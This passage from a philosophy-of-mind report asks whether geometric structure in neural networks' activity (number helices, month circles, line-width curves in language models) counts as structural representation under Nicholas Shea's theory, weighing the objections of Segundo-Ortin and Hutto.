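Segundo-Ortin and Hutto criticise an argument that they attribute to defenders of structural representation such as O'Brien and Opie. According to this argument, a structure can mirror something more or less accurately, so it has conditions under which it is accurate, and therefore has content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that people can be right or wrong when they work out the moon's position from the height of the tide, but the tide itself isn't right or wrong about the moon.

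They also deny that a system needs content to respond to its mistakes. A machine with a set of keys, only one of which opens a lock, can try them one by one, moving on when a key won't turn and stopping when one does. It responds to the mismatch between key and lock without representing that anything is the case.

The tide is a good objection to the view that similarity is enough for content, but Shea also requires the similarity to help a system perform its task functions, and the tide has none. The machine with the keys is more of a problem for Gładziejewski's requirement that error be detectable, which Shea doesn't share.

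Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's criticism of teleosemantics applies more directly to Shea, since he also appeals to functions. They say that a frog's history can explain why it snaps at black dots, but not whether it represents them as black dots, flies or food. Shea accepts that such contents can be unclear or indeterminate. They think that real content has to pick things out under a particular description. That is reasonable to expect of a sentence, but it is less obvious that a rat's map must meet the same standard to explain how the rat finds food.

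Segundo-Ortin and Hutto also object to the evidence from rats. In an experiment by Johnson and Redish (2007), rats often paused at a junction in a maze. While a rat stood still, its place cells fired in sequences that ran down one arm and then the other. This looks like planning, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say that such sequences "presumably" serve as a basis for it. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto argue that planning would require some part of the brain to evaluate the routes and act on the result, and that nobody has shown where or how this happens. Johnson and Redish also said that the sequences would not be enough for planning without such mechanisms.

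Shea has since conceded that the evidence isn't conclusive, so this objection succeeds against anyone who treats the rat's map as an established fact. It shows only that rats may not meet his conditions, not that the conditions are wrong. The experiment that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine could help settle whether rats use the match between co-activation and distance. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto probably still wouldn't accept that the rats represent anything, because they already allow that a brain could use such a match without content.

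The wider dispute is unsettled. Facchin remarks in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* that people have now made almost every possible claim about structural representations. *Situated Neural Representations* nevertheless describes a widespread consensus that they are the kind of representation that matters in cognitive neuroscience. It defines a structural representation as one that partially matches its target, guides behaviour and can work without current signals from the target, but it does not require that errors be detectable. Williams notes that many defenders of structural accounts now require the match to be exploitable, while others appeal to related ideas such as interpretation or the guidance of action.

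## When does geometry inside a neural network represent anything?

Artificial neural networks are much easier to experiment on than rats. A network passes an input, such as an image or text, through layers of units, each with a numerical activity level. Researchers can record every unit, change any of them and see how the output changes. They often find that the arrangement of activity patterns matches a structure in the world. For example, a language model's patterns for the twelve months lie in order around a circle. On Shea's account, such a match helps determine what the patterns represent only if the network uses it.

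### Measuring the geometry

To measure the geometry of a layer, researchers give the network a set of inputs and record the activity of every unit for each one. Each pattern of activity is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The researchers calculate the distance between every pair of points and put the results in a matrix. They then make a second matrix of how much the inputs themselves differ, and check how well the two correlate. Some use a similarity measure instead of distance. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use the inner product hᵢ·hⱼ of the patterns for inputs i and j, from which the distances follow:

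|hᵢ − hⱼ|² = hᵢ·hᵢ + hⱼ·hⱼ − 2hᵢ·hⱼ

Here is an invented example, with four pictures of dots and a layer of only two units.

| Picture | Border | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dot | plain | 10 | 0 |
| 2 dots | red | 20 | 1 |
| 3 dots | red | 30 | 1 |
| 4 dots | plain | 40 | 0 |

The distance between any two patterns is almost exactly ten times the difference in dots. The patterns for one dot and two dots are √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, apart, and those for one dot and four dots are 30 apart. So the layer's matrix matches the matrix for number nearly perfectly.

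But suppose the network's task is to detect red borders, and its output depends only on unit 2. Shuffling the values of unit 1 among the pictures would destroy the match with number without affecting the network's performance. Another network could have the same four patterns but use unit 1 to output the number of dots, and we couldn't distinguish the two networks from their matrices.

Theiss and colleagues prove that this problem is general in networks with one layer between input and output. Adding a unit that doesn't affect the output, like unit 1, changes the geometry without changing what the network computes, and so does duplicating a unit and dividing its influence between the copies. They also trained small networks on a simple logic problem and found that similarity matrices could be nearly uncorrelated between enlarged networks that computed exactly the same function, and highly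 correlated between networks that computed different functions.

They also give conditions under which the geometry becomes informative again. If we choose the version of a network with the smallest norm (roughly, the smallest weights), each feature affects the geometry according to how much it contributes to the output. A researcher who wants to infer use from geometry therefore needs some reason to think that training produced such a network.

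### Organised families

Even if the later layers do use unit 1, the patterns may only be organised, like the bees' dances, and the distances between them would then represent nothing. In his 2023 paper on organised representations, Shea illustrates organisation with the lanterns that warned American colonists of the British army. One lantern meant that the army was coming by land, and two meant by sea. Shea calls this system nominal because similarities between the signals have no significance. If a lantern's brightness had shown the size of the army, the signals would have formed an organised family, in which similar signals have similar contents according to one rule that covers them all.

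The invented network that counts dots has an organised family of states. It receives one picture at a time, so it is in the state for two dots or the state for three, and nothing in it responds to the distance between those states. That distance appears only in the researchers' matrix. Shea says that patterns of activity in deep networks (those with many layers) are typically organised. Applying this to the matrices goes beyond what he says, but it suggests that a good match will often be evidence of organisation at most.

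Shea describes a network whose later layers divide the space of patterns into ten regions and treat all patterns within a region alike. The regions then work as symbols, and distances within them have no significance. In a mixed case, each region might stand for a category of object, while position within the region represents the object's size, provided that later layers use position in this way.

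Organisation is useful because it makes some computations easy. In Shea's example, two neurons fire at rates proportional to the numbers of items in two collections, and a third neuron fires at the sum of their rates, so it can represent the total. The same circuit works for any two numbers within its range, whereas an animal with separate detectors for 3, 7 and 11 would need a separate response for each combination. The circuit isn't an example of structural representation, because the third neuron adds the two rates and no relation between the rates represents anything.

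One objection is that we could interpret the circuit as computing almost anything by choosing what its firing rates represent. If a rate of r stood for 2ʳ, rates of 2 and 3 would stand for 4 and 8, and their sum, 5, would stand for 32, so the circuit would be multiplying. If we can always reinterpret a mechanism in this way, it seems trivial to say that its organisation suits it to a particular computation.

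Shea replies that we can't choose the transitions and contents freely. The transitions must play a real causal role in the system, and the contents must come from exploitable relations that the states have to the world, such as correlations. So the circuit can be used for multiplication only if its rates vary with the logarithms of the quantities. Shea admits that these conditions don't determine a single interpretation. If the rates also correlate with the surface area of the items, the circuit could be adding areas. He relies on the system's task to narrow the options, and says that he is listing the ingredients of a theory, not giving a complete one. This seems enough to answer the charge of triviality, but it makes what a network represents depend heavily on what its task is.

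### Networks that compare their own states

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, discusses systems in which distances between patterns of activity affect processing. He treats patterns across a layer, not single units, as the network's representational vehicles. A basic deep network learns many separate responses to different kinds of input, and the right response to one kind often reveals little about the right response to another. Shea contrasts this with game-playing systems that have an episodic memory, which stores each situation the system has met, what it did and how much reward followed.

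When such a system meets a new situation, it estimates an action's value by averaging that action's results in similar stored situations, with more weight on the most similar. Suppose moving left earned 8 points in one stored situation, weighted 0.75, and 4 points in a second, weighted 0.25. The estimate is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 points. It would be lower if the new situation were closer to the second stored situation.

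Shea uses this example to introduce what he calls non-content-specific computation, in which the same operation applies whatever the states represent. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) cites his argument as evidence that modern networks do more than learn specific pairs of inputs and outputs. One could go further and call the distance between the current and stored patterns a structural representation of how similar the situations are. The distance has the same sort of effect whichever patterns are involved, and the similarity between situations matters to winning the game.

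### Two tests

Shea's conditions of sensitivity and significance suggest two questions about any geometry in a network. The first is whether changing the relation between patterns systematically changes later processing. The second is whether the matching relation in the world matters to the task the network was trained on. The following experiments were not designed to test Shea's theory, and applying his conditions to them is this report's interpretation, not his or the researchers'.

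Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, changed the geometry directly. They showed pictures of black and white dots to twelve trained image networks and found the directions in which activity varied with the number of dots and with the proportion that were white. They then changed the angle between the two sets of directions by up to 15 degrees either way, without altering the networks' weights. Widening the angle made little difference to how accurately they could read off the two quantities, but deleting the directions for one quantity then did less damage to the reading of the other. Accuracy fell when they made the activity patterns for different pictures overlap more.

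Cho and colleagues read off the quantities with their own decoders, not with the networks' later layers, so they did not test whether the networks themselves are sensitive to this geometry. Their results show how a system could use it, but not that these networks do.

Experiments on arithmetic come closer, because they measure a model's own answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add by rotation, as on a clock. On the circle that repeats every 10, each number is 36 degrees further around than the last, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. For 7 + 5, the angles add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position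 of 2, the last digit of 12.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model one addition problem and replaced its internal state for the first number with the point on the helix for a different number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer to the new problem. In the model GPT-J, the score rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the model's real state for that number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work.

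The experiment is clearer evidence of organisation than of structural representation. A number's position on the helix systematically affects the answer, and the order of the numbers matters to addition. But much as in Shea's circuit of three neurons, the states for two numbers combine to produce the state for their sum, and no relation between the first two states needs to represent anything.

The circle of months is an example of a match that a model doesn't use where one would expect. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than going halfway round the circle.

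Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high), and never gave a month. They also traced the addition to 28 units in layer 18. Switching these off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. At the point in the text where the model works out its answer, the circle of months didn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

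The order of the months matters to these questions, and the circle matches that order, but the model's addition doesn't depend on the match. The circle might still help with something else, since Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model gets from 14 to February.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied the same model at layer 28, where it has formed its answer. They moved its state from one day of the week to another, either along the curve through the days or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order, while along the straight line they jumped between days that aren't next to each other. Distances along the curve also correlated strongly with differences between the model's outputs (0.99 for days and 0.89 for months).

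The last layers therefore respond systematically to where a state lies on the curve. But Wurgaft and colleagues compared routes through the existing geometry without rearranging it. As with the scrambled bee code, later layers might handle each position correctly even if the days were in a different order along the curve.

The choice of layer also matters. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the geometry it studied was clearest in layers 16 to 27, but that interventions there changed the model's confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06.

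### Counting characters in a line

The best candidate for a structural representation comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of line breaks by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026). Some text has a fixed maximum line width, so a language model must anticipate where each line will end to predict the text well. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this accurately, although it receives text as a series of numbered chunks that don't show how many characters they contain.

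Gurnee and colleagues found that as the number of characters so far in a line goes from 1 to 150, the model's states follow a twisting curve that needs only about six dimensions. In one test, 42 characters into a line, they replaced the average state for 42 with the average state for other counts, and the model changed its prediction about whether the line would break. Deleting the dimensions that contain the curve had a large effect only where a line break came next. So the model relies on where its state lies on the curve, and the count matters to the task.

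They compare these states to place cells, but how the model uses the count matters more here. The model also has a curve of states for the width of earlier lines, and components called attention heads compare the two curves. An attention head matches the state at the current point in the text against states at earlier points, and passes on information from those that match best. Certain heads rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before the rotation, the similarity between the count and width states is at most about 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match, and afterwards it is close to 1. These heads therefore respond strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

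Here the count state and the width state are present together, and the relation between them affects what happens next. One could say that a close match between them represents that the end of the line is near.

This match may not meet Shea's requirement that the relation between vehicles exist independently of how later processing reacts to them, because the match is strong only after the head has rotated the curves. But the same rotation works for every width, which suggests that the curves already had similar shapes and that the head isn't just a look-up table.

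The other doubt, which is harder to answer, is that the head may simply subtract the count from the width, much as Shea's third neuron adds two firing rates. In that case the model has two organised families of states and a useful computation, but no structural representation. Changing the model's states wouldn't easily settle this, because adding ten to both the count and the width should leave the prediction the same either way. Shea's distinction depends on whether a relation between vehicles itself plays a causal role, and it isn't always clear what that would mean in a network that computes with inner products.

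### Does training give a network functions?

On Shea's theory, none of these states has content unless the network has task functions. Training looks like a good source of task functions. It adjusts a network's weights to bring its outputs closer to a target, and the trained network produces certain outputs because similar outputs reduced its errors in the past. Shea's 2018 theory explicitly includes learning among the processes that can stabilise an outcome, and in 2021 he links the patterns of activity in a deep network to the tasks it was trained to perform.

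Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Shea's 2018 theory to recent AI models. They discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by lightning. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it as he interacted with the world and learned from the results. Landau and Keren conclude that a model could have representations without an evolutionary history.

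Landau and Keren don't think geometry alone shows what a model represents, however. They criticise the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", according to which the geometries of large models are becoming more alike because the models are all approaching the structure of reality. Similar geometry in two models doesn't determine what either model represents. Landau and Keren think we also need to know what the geometric patterns do when the models perform particular tasks.

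A neural network can carry information about number before it has been trained. Cho and colleagues found that 7.7% of the units they examined in an image network with random weights responded selectively to particular numbers of dots, compared with 5.7% after training. A classifier trained on the random network's activity could pick the picture with more dots 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the trained network. On Shea's theory, representation depends on history, and the random network presumably represents nothing because nothing has stabilised any of its outputs. But the classifier did learn to compare numbers, so the network and classifier together might have a function that the network alone lacks. The trained network may not represent number either, because it learned to label photographs and the experiments don't show that responding to the number of dots helps it do that.

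Task functions must also be robust. Llama correctly answered 82% of the questions about moving forward from a month by a year or less, and most of its mistakes came when it had to go past December. This seems fairly robust, but Shea's theory doesn't give an exact threshold.

It is harder to say what a language model's functions are about. Models like Llama learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. This isn't a problem for line breaks, because the characters are part of the text. But the order of the months might explain the model's success directly, or only because people write about the months in that order. Shea requires an unmediated explanation, so the answer affects whether the model's states represent the months or just the words for them. The months themselves would have a more direct role if training rewarded the model for success in the world, such as booking a meeting in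 the correct month.
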